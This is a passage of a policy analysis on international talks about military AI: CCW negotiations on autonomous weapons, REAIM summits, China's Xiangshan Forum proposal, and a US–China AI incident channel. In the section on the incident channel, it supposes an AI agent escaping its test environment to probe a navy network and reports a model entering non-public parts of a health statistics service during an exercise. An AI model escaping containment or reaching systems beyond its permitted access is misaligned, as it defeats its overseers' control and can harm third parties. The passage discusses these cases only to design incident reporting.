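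The General Assembly had already arranged consultations on autonomous weapons through resolution 79/62, and states met for them in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. These were the first UN talks on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). More than sixty UN members do not belong to the CCW and can only observe its talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group, told the New York meeting that what diplomats had first discussed as "a concern of the future" was now "a topic of today" (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

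The meeting on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that it was the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices, and that campaigners and other non-governmental organisations attended along with states. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), had proposed the meeting. When the Dutch delegate introduced the resolution, 63 states had already co-sponsored it. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," the delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript.

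The resolution asked states to share perspectives on the Secretary-General's conclusions, opportunities and challenges, proposals for norms, and next steps. Delegations could discuss risk assessment and confidence-building measures under any of these headings over the three days, but they did not have to agree on either or explain how they test their AI systems.

An informal exchange is a modest format, but it suits a subject on which many states have no settled policy. China's paper, for example, proposed risk tiers without listing any, and the exchange lets other delegations ask what they would be. Its main limitation is that the United States and Russia voted against holding it. They could still attend, but neither had shown much interest in a UN process that might produce rules.

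### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 61 of 96 countries had endorsed the closing text. The share of attending countries that endorsed the summit text fell from 64% to 41% in seventeen months.

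The declaration was voluntary, like its predecessors. Its principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. They also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allowed. Sharing this information comes closest to what rivals would need from one another, but the national security exception lets each government withhold what a rival would most want to know.

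The United States had endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul, so its refusal was new. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. A researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said some states were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Governments want responsible limits on military AI, but each fears restricting itself while an adversary does not.

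These explanations fit the United States better than China, which had already declined to endorse the Seoul text when relations between Washington and Europe were good. China has long said it prefers to discuss military AI at the UN, and it supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. But the fear of one-sided limits applies to China as well.

The REAIM summits were meant to make progress by letting willing states go ahead without the others. The A Coruña text was more specific than earlier ones, and fewer states signed it. One summit does not establish a trend, and the change of government in Washington probably explains part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that governments that sign a vague text may not sign a detailed one later.

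### The rolling text

Meanwhile, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts was drafting text that might become a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its mandate from 2023 was to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what form the instrument would take (CCW 2025). In den Bosch called this wording "a carefully crafted formula". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so delegations could work on the same draft while disagreeing about whether it would bind them.

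Diplomats call the draft a rolling text because the chair revises it as the talks go on. Square brackets mark the words they have not agreed on. The version of 18 December 2025 opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state that accepts one paragraph can still withdraw its support if it dislikes another.

That version characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This is far broader than China's 2018 definition because it would include a loitering munition that its operator could call back by radio.

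The word "and" could still cause disputes over which weapons the definition covers. If an operator marks a column of trucks on a screen and the munition chooses which one to hit, a lawyer could argue that a human identified the target, so the weapon falls outside the definition. Another could reply that the operator identified only a group, and that the machine had to identify the individual truck. Armies would have a reason to design weapons that exploit this ambiguity.

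In the GGE on LAWS text from December, even the phrase introducing this definition was in brackets. The phrase would limit the definition to the scope of the CCW and the purpose of the instrument. Because the CCW deals with armed conflict, this would make the definition harder to cite elsewhere, for instance in a treaty negotiated in New York or in rules for police forces. A state's position on the phrase would therefore depend on whether it wants the definition to set a wider precedent.

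The drafts of 2024 and 2025 would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibitions would cover weapons that armies cannot use lawfully, such as those that are indiscriminate by nature or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and control. Much of this repeats existing law, but it would settle how the law applies to these weapons. The regulations would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which an army could meet by limiting a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

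An operator might, for example, let a loitering munition attack only military trucks, within three kilometres of a road junction, for twenty minutes. The operator still would not approve the strike, but could check the area shortly beforehand and have some reason to expect no buses there. If the munition could search a whole province for two days, the operator's knowledge would be out of date long before the attack. Limits on time and area are more useful than a general demand for human control because commanders can write them into an order and investigators can check them afterwards.

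Delegations disagreed over whether to use the word "judgement" or "control". The United States has long preferred "judgement", the word used in the Pentagon's directive. A commander who decides to launch a weapon under suitable conditions has exercised judgement, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. Supporters of a treaty prefer "control", which suggests a continuing ability to affect what the weapon does. The draft's phrase included both words, which postponed the choice between them.

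By September 2025, 42 states had said the draft was ready for treaty negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Ambassador In den Bosch continued to revise the text, and on 28 January 2026 he explained the latest changes online to observers, including campaigners and states outside the treaty. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes that meeting.

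The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's remarks to the committee preparing the review conference. It had agreed on a set of elements but had still not decided whether they would be binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text defining these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

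Agreeing on a common text was an achievement, because the Group had struggled for nine years to agree on the subject of its own talks. However, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames the two countries. Løvold supports a treaty and is not neutral, but the consensus rule encourages such weakening, and it happened again two months later.

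### Five days and a night in November

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference had to decide what the expert group should do next, but it did not have to write a treaty that week.

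Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority of states still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

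The table follows the wording of the proposed mandate through the week, as Løvold describes it.

| Stage | Proposed task for the expert group | What it would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The result would be a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Nothing, since all the main terms were in brackets |
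| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law | A treaty, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Some of the text would be binding |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | The type of rules, but not whether they would bind |
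| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Neither |

Supporters of a treaty made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning they had given up the promise of a binding result, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres had also used. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. If so, further concessions on the substance could not have kept "negotiate" in the text.

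The United States and Russia gave different reasons for resisting. The US delegation preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper, in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both positions lead to a vote against a treaty, but a government that accepts voluntary norms might still agree to a detailed text on testing and human judgement, while one that considers existing law sufficient has less reason to want any new text.

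JURIST, Løvold and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) all name the United States and Russia, but not China, as leading opponents. China might still have rejected a strong treaty. It had abstained on the Assembly's resolution a year earlier, and a state that expects others to object can stay silent and avoid the blame.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The 128 parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST reports that the group is to recommend one or the other. The group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a protocol. Either could also block a protocol when the parties meet to consider the result.

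The new mandate is stronger than the old one in one respect, because it requires the Group to write the instrument itself. From 2024 to 2026 the Group worked on "elements of an instrument", which could have remained a list of ideas. If the Group succeeds, governments that want a treaty will have a complete text they could adopt in Geneva or take elsewhere.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the argument about it suggested, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding text. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, on Russia's own proposal, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. The loss of "protocol" was more serious, because the Geneva mandate now names only an instrument as the goal, while the cybercrime mandate named a convention.

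The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Thöni was right that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible that week. But supporters had asked for a mandate to negotiate and were only allowed to draft a text whose legal status their opponents can still decide.

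The mandate also leaves out most military AI. A program that recommends targets to an officer or warns of an incoming attack does not meet the rolling text's definition if a human makes the decision. Even if the talks succeed completely in 2028, only the Assembly's informal exchanges and voluntary texts such as the A Coruña declaration would cover these systems.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations to all UN members, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or a group of governments could organise its own conference, as Canada did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. In both cases, Russia and the United States could stay away or vote no, but they could not prevent a treaty.

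A majority of the General Assembly could convene a process open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution received 164 votes, about 85% of the membership, but it urged the CCW to finish its work, so some of those governments may vote against moving the talks to the Assembly. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in November are a better guide to support for a treaty, though they include states that were only "open" to one. That support would probably be enough to start negotiations, but with a much smaller majority than the Assembly's votes suggest.

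It is harder to judge what a treaty could achieve without the main military powers. The least encouraging precedent is the nuclear ban treaty, which had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the UN's account of that year's votes. None of them had nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind mostly states that do not build the most advanced ones, and it would not reduce the risk that a Chinese and an American drone start a clash by mistake.

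The landmine ban did more, because many of its members had mines and destroyed them. It also made mines less acceptable, which can affect governments that never signed. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work in similar ways. Its members might refuse to buy drones that target people without an operator's approval, which would shrink the market for them. A member state whose army fought beside US forces would also have to ask how US drones choose their targets.

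Recent events have weakened this argument. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it and was using mines in Ukraine. Poland also abstained on that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. A ban that binds a country but not its most dangerous neighbour can lose members when they feel threatened, and autonomous drones are likely to be more useful to a small army than mines. Threatened countries would be more likely to keep rules that limit where and for how long a drone may search than a complete ban, because such rules take away less of the drone's military value.

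The main argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is still that the major military powers belong to it, but after twelve years the talks have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons.

The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for a compromise between staying in a consensus-based forum and leaving it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria used the consensus rule to block the treaty at the end of a UN conference. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with China and Russia abstaining. China joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

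Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons could copy this by taking part in the drafting until 2028 and announcing now that they will take the text to the Assembly if one or two states block it. The threat would give Russia and the United States a reason to shape the text instead of delaying it. Staying would also keep the major armies' technical knowledge in the talks longer than leaving now would. But the two countries could use those years to remove everything useful from the text, as they largely did with the mandate, and leave nothing worth putting to a vote. To avoid this, the 98 states would need their own draft, with the limits on targets, time and area that they are not prepared to give up.

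## September to December 2026: the Xiangshan proposal and the US–China incident channel

The mandate that the CCW's parties agreed on in November 2026 leaves out most military AI. Within ten days in September, China had proposed talks on military AI in general to all states and had agreed with the United States to hold separate talks on AI. China's proposal, which Dong Jun made at the Xiangshan Forum on 16 September, is explicitly about military uses but is only one passage in a speech. The US–China talks led to an agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but public statements do not make clear whether it covers military systems.

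### Dong Jun's sentence on AI

Dong made the proposal in one long sentence. Sputnik's *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, lists it among four kinds of cooperation, after support for multilateral bodies and before peacekeeping, naval escorts and disaster relief. Dong warned of two dangers in emerging fields, abuse for military purposes and risks that spread across boundaries. He said all parties should therefore prepare early and consult on holding security dialogues on AI, outer space, the deep sea and similar fields. He also urged them to do more to assess risks, share experience and make rules, so that the new technologies benefit humanity.

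English-language outlets shortened the Chinese wording. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reported that Dong called for "international cooperation", and the headline of CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) describes him as seeking more dialogue. The Chinese wording sets some tasks for the dialogues but is also further from an actual meeting.

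| Phrase in the speech | Literal meaning | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| *gongshang kaizhan* (共商开展) | Consult together on holding | Who calls the first meeting? |
| *anquan duihua* (安全对话) | Security dialogue | Do officials, officers or scholars take part? |
| *fengxian yanpan* (风险研判) | Studying and judging risks | By what method, and who sees the result? |
| *jingyan gongxiang* (经验共享) | Sharing experience | Does this include accidents and failed tests? |
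| *guize zhiding* (规则制定) | Making rules | Would the rules bind anyone? |

*Fengxian yanpan*, usually translated as "risk assessment", does not specify a procedure here or in China's April 2025 paper on military AI. Dong used the same verb, *yanpan*, earlier in the speech, when he advised states to judge and defuse risks in time so that small disagreements do not become large ones. That use does not imply measuring error rates or writing test plans. Dong's speechwriters could have chosen *pinggu*, the paper's word for a formal assessment. An army could satisfy the phrase they chose by having a few analysts write a memo on trends in AI.

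The looser phrase may still suit a first meeting, because two navies could discuss how false alarms arise in ship-recognition software without either admitting that it uses such software. A formal assessment would require them to describe the software they use.

"Abuse for military purposes" (*junshihua lanyong*) is also ambiguous. It could mean that any military use of AI is an abuse, or that only some uses are. China's armed forces use AI, so Dong presumably meant only some uses, but he did not say which.

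Grouping AI with outer space and the deep sea fits Chinese policy, which treats all three as new fields that still have few rules. Treaties of 1967 and 1971 already ban nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, and states can describe a violation by what is located there. AI is harder to regulate by location because it is a component that an army can put into a satellite, a submarine or an office computer. A joint dialogue might help states agree on uncrewed submarines, for example, which involve both AI and the deep sea, but it could also let a dispute over satellites delay a simple agreement on drones.

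As Sputnik reports it, the speech gives no participants, timetable, draft text or institution for the dialogues. The UN resolution that arranged the June 2026 exchanges on military AI specified a city and a list of topics. A foreign ministry that wanted to accept Dong's proposal would first have to ask Beijing what the dialogues would involve. "Action is the key and outcomes the ultimate measure", Dong said of global security governance in the same speech, and by that standard the proposal had not yet achieved anything.

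### Red lines, audits and lagging rules

The forum's other speakers were more specific than the minister. On 15 September, the day before the speech, Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, moderated a session on AI safety governance. Obaid Al Ketbi, the former general from the United Arab Emirates, said there that governments should manage AI by tiers and draw clear red lines for military operations. He also wanted security audits of multinational AI companies that work in conflict areas. According to Feng and Shen, he said the public should know who developed a technology, who uses it and for what purpose.

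The audits are the most original part of the proposal. If a foreign company supplied an army with a model that sorts drone video, auditors could check how the company tested the model and whether it logs the model's recommendations, without seeing the army's plans. The company's home government could make the audit a condition for an export licence. But the audit would reveal little about how officers use the recommendations, and it would not cover armies that build their own software. Al Ketbi did not say who would carry out the audits, and US and Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept auditors from each other's countries.

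The next afternoon, eight sessions ran at the same time. The PLA Daily's *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道* (2026) covers the three on arms control, the military use of emerging technology, and space. Guo Xiaobing, who directs the arms control centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said that nuclear arms control has fairly mature treaties and inspection methods. In these emerging fields, Guo said, the technology changes quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and is in the hands of many actors, so rules lag behind and verification is difficult.

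Zhao Weibin, a researcher at the forum's secretariat, complained of too much "soft law" and no "hard law", meaning many voluntary texts and no binding ones. Zhao cited space, where the main treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s, and cyberspace, which has no generally accepted binding rules. According to the newspaper, several experts saw the same problem in emerging fields generally. China is partly responsible for the problem in AI, since it abstained in 2025 when the General Assembly urged progress towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Dong's proposal would add to the soft law unless "rule-making" meant a treaty.

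David Santoro of the Pacific Forum thought AI arms control was not yet possible and wanted governments to use dialogue to "exchange insights on how we see that technology". Such an exchange is close to Dong's *yanpan* and probably the most that a first meeting could achieve. Guo's account of the obstacles supports Santoro's caution, although Guo spoke of difficulty rather than impossibility.

### What speakers had said at earlier forums

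Much of Dong's sentence repeats positions already presented at the forum. Xie's *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026), a commentary in the PLA Daily on the eve of the speech, traces China's approach back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced less than two weeks before the 2023 forum. Xie, who works at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, warns that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement and that an out-of-control autonomous system could escalate a conflict.

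Xie also recalls two foreign guests at earlier forums who asked for much more than dialogue. Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a binding international regime for AI and similar technologies, to keep autonomous weapons under effective human control. Lampros Stergioulas, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI, compared the possible dangers of military AI to those of nuclear weapons and wanted international agreements to prevent them. Xie concludes from such remarks that participants agreed on human control and international rules. That agreement is quite limited, because Carbonnier asked for binding rules, while Xie's own recommendations call only for turning consensus into "effective" ones.

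At the 2025 forum, Chinese speakers had put more weight on who writes the rules. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025) quotes Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University, warning that unequal technical capabilities were reducing the influence of the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) on standards for AI. You Guangrong of the Academy of Military Science called for global collaboration because uncrewed and AI-powered equipment blurs the line between military and civilian uses. Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that governing military AI had become a "fundamental consensus".

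These remarks cover the military danger, the shared technology and the demand for common rules, which are all the elements of the 2026 proposal except the specific offer of talks.

### An opening to rivals, or to the Global South?

One reading is that Dong wanted to start real talks. China has warned about miscalculation and escalation through military AI since its 2021 position paper. It had a new reason to worry after a false AI-assisted report led the US military to plan the interception of a Chinese ship in spring 2026. Guo's frank list of obstacles suggests that Chinese specialists have thought about what an agreement would need. US and Iranian representatives were at the forum to hear such arguments.

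Dong may instead have been addressing developing countries and criticising the United States. He told the forum that development was the greatest guarantee of security for the Global South, and he urged countries to oppose exclusive blocs. He promised to support the coordination of the UN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, ASEAN and the African Union. Of these, the United States belongs only to the UN. The PLA Daily's report contrasts China with "individual countries" that use their technological lead to seek absolute military hegemony. Vladimir Norov, a former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, told the forum that AI must not become an exclusive club, and he welcomed China's plan for a world AI cooperation organisation.

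Wu Shicun, who runs a Chinese centre for ocean governance, explained the forum's appeal to such countries. "Even the defense minister of a small developing country has an opportunity to speak," he told the Global Times. These governments have an interest in military AI because they buy drones and may fight wars with them. In Geneva and New York, they have also seen large powers block or ignore rules that most states wanted.

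The timing also fits the second reading. On 15 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a congressional committee that Washington had to restrict other countries' access to advanced chips, and accused Chinese developers of stealing from US models. Calling for openness the next day was an easy way for China to draw a contrast, though the forum's date had already been set.

The second reading explains the wording of the proposal better. If Dong had mainly wanted an answer from the Pentagon, he could have proposed something it could accept or refuse, such as a meeting of naval officers on drones that approach crewed ships. Instead, he appealed to all parties on three broad subjects, which gave no particular government anything to answer. He could still have been sincere, because a government can want both fewer accidents and more support from other governments. Officials trying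 to reduce accidents would next send a draft agenda to the governments whose forces they meet at sea, while officials seeking support would repeat the appeal at the next conference.

### AI joins the trade talks

China took a more concrete step through its trade officials. The Chinese and US delegations discussed AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the US in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, led by diplomats and White House officials.

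Bessent announced that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language US newspaper 星島日報. The article also reports that the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline. They hoped to reach a common view on risks including loss of control over AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

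Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Donald Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that the governments had agreed on a dialogue, with its next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments described the arrangement rather differently.

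| | US description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | Prompt warning of serious incidents involving either side's "SI" models | Communication about AI-related incidents |
| Expected work | Methods of testing models before release; keeping human judgement in command | No specific work areas in the public summary |
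| Wider rules | Trump opposes global regulation of AI | The UN should be the main channel |

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI. The White House said both leaders had chosen the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's announcements still used "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter for the channel, because a navy's ship-recognition program is plainly artificial intelligence but few engineers would call it a superintelligent model.

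A foreign journalist asked China's foreign ministry on 28 September whether the arrangement was closer to Washington's approach than to Beijing's. The journalist pointed out that China had long argued for broad multilateral rules, while the United States preferred something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. He did not say whether China's position had changed. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that he also called the dialogue part of building "strategic stability" between the two countries.

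The journalist had a point, because twelve days after Dong invited everyone to discuss new dialogues, the only new mechanism China had agreed to was bilateral and narrow. China may have just accepted what it could get, since the United States would not accept the wider version. The choice also suggests that Beijing sees some practical value in warnings about AI incidents, because the agreement won it little praise from developing countries.

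The most detailed Chinese description of what should come next is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November. The article proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to do so. These are the right questions, but the article is not a government document and does not commit China to any answers.

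### The November round

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

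A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents either side would have to report, or what the recipient should do after an alert.

Meanwhile, relations on technology were worsening. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, and on 16 November its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. When asked about the supply-chain agreement that day, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

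Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also discussed trade, Iran and farm exports, which left little time for the details of an incident channel. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the two leaders' public positions that day.

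The presidents met, but it is less certain that officials held the separate round planned for November. The officials could have met without announcing it. After the summit, Bessent and Trump described agreements between the two presidents rather than the results of an expert session.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. This does not strictly contradict his rejection of global regulation, because two countries can write rules that apply only to themselves. He did not say what the rules would cover or who would write them.

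Bessent's claim on the same day was about military AI. AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it in one interview: first, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"; second, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and third, that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an offensive with 500 loitering munitions and lets their software choose every target. The offensive satisfies the third version, because a human launched it, but arguably breaks the first, because nobody took part in the individual decisions to strike. A single autonomous strike might also be too small to count as "major" under the second or third version.

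The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower, but it required human "control", while Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved". Both governments published the Lima sentence, whereas Bessent's account is that of one US official on television. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

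### What the channel still lacks

Godek and Elmgren's proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, with its regular meetings and narrow scope, is a useful standard for the new channel. Its name implies that states would use it both to discuss risks in advance and to deal with incidents when they happen. To serve both purposes, the US–China channel would need at least the functions in this table.

| Function | Public position by late November 2026 |
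|---|---|
| Regular meetings | One session in September and another planned for November |
| A narrow scope | None: the subject is the risks and benefits of AI |
| A shared definition of an incident | None published |
| Named contact points | None published |
| An agreed response to an alert | None published |
| A joint review afterwards | Not mentioned |

The channel meets only the first requirement, and only in part. The two sessions are linked to trade talks and summits, so the AI dialogue may depend on how those go. Trump and Xi extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, officials who deal mainly with tariffs may have no reason to meet. China has previously suspended maritime and arms control talks over unrelated disputes.

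The scope is also much wider than Godek and Elmgren recommended. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation turned a discussion of AI risks towards export controls. Changing the subject this way will be even easier in talks that grew out of trade consultations, while the US is tightening its chip rules. A dialogue limited to incidents would give both delegations grounds to refuse such a change of subject.

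The other functions would matter if, for example, an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped its test environment at night and started probing a US Navy supply network. US analysts would see an intrusion from China and might reasonably take it for preparation for an attack. Something similar has already happened between countries that are not rivals. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026.

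The company first has to tell its government, which requires a domestic reporting rule. An official in Beijing then has to decide whether the event counts. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the countries lack shared criteria for this decision and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

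A threshold based on seriousness alone would be hard to apply quickly. One based on where the incident has effects would be easier. If, for example, agents escaped from tests in China 300 times a year and three of them reached US computers, reporting every escape would send Washington almost one alert a day, and 99% would need no action. Reporting only those that reach the other country would reduce the number to three. This rule would miss an agent that is still copying itself inside China and might soon cross the border, so the two sides would need an exception for incidents that the company cannot contain.

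The alert must also reach someone who can act on it. If Beijing calls the US Treasury while the Navy is preparing its response at the Pentagon, the warning may arrive too late. The Navy also needs a reason to believe the warning, because a state could describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Beijing could name the addresses the agent is using and promise to shut it down within an hour. US analysts could then check whether the probing stopped. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and a list of addresses would probably qualify. Chan also warns that distrust could hinder even this limited sharing.

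The Navy example concerns a civilian agent that strays into a military network. It is less clear whether the channel would cover a failure of military software. Bessent described it as a way to warn of serious incidents involving either side's SI models, and he expected work on tests before release, which suggests commercial models. Xinhua's phrase "AI-related incidents" is broad enough to include a naval drone that turns towards a foreign frigate. No public text excludes military systems, but none names a defence ministry or an armed force as a participant. The presidents' pledge on military decisions concerns human involvement before an attack and does not oblige anyone to report an accident, so it does not settle the question.

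Even a channel that covered armed forces would miss some of the most dangerous errors, because a state cannot send an alert about a mistake it has not noticed. When US officers planned to intercept the Chinese ship in spring 2026, they believed the false report. In such a case the other side would have to start the conversation, for instance by asking why US ships were approaching and what evidence the US had. The channel therefore needs to carry questions as well as warnings, and it needs to oblige the recipient of a question to check whether AI contributed to the decision.

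A joint review after each incident would help the two governments improve their threshold and procedures. They could also test the channel before an incident occurs. One side could report a fictional incident at a time the other had not chosen, and both could record how long the message took to reach an officer with authority over the forces involved. If the message got no further than a trade official, they would know to fix that problem first.

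## Why the talks have not produced binding commitments

An incident channel could help the United States and China explain an accident, but it would not limit the weapons either country deploys. After twelve years of talks, no treaty on military AI limits them either. The consensus rule and disputes over definitions explain much of the delay in Geneva, but they do not fully explain the lack of a treaty, because the United States and China could sign one with each other without any other state's consent.

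Four other obstacles apply even to two countries negotiating alone. Neither can easily check what the other's software does, and each gains if it deploys AI while the other holds back. They also distrust each other's technology policies, and private companies build much of the technology. The gain from deploying alone probably matters most, because states seldom give up weapons they expect to need. Verification probably matters less, since states have signed treaties they could not verify and have let verifiable ones lapse.

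### Why software is harder to count than missiles

AI does not yet have a verification test equivalent to the neutron measurements used in nuclear arms control, which any trained expert could repeat. Under US–Russian nuclear treaties, inspectors confirmed the number of re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads to their targets) on deployed missiles and counted the weapons on bombers, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Sometimes they also needed instruments. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

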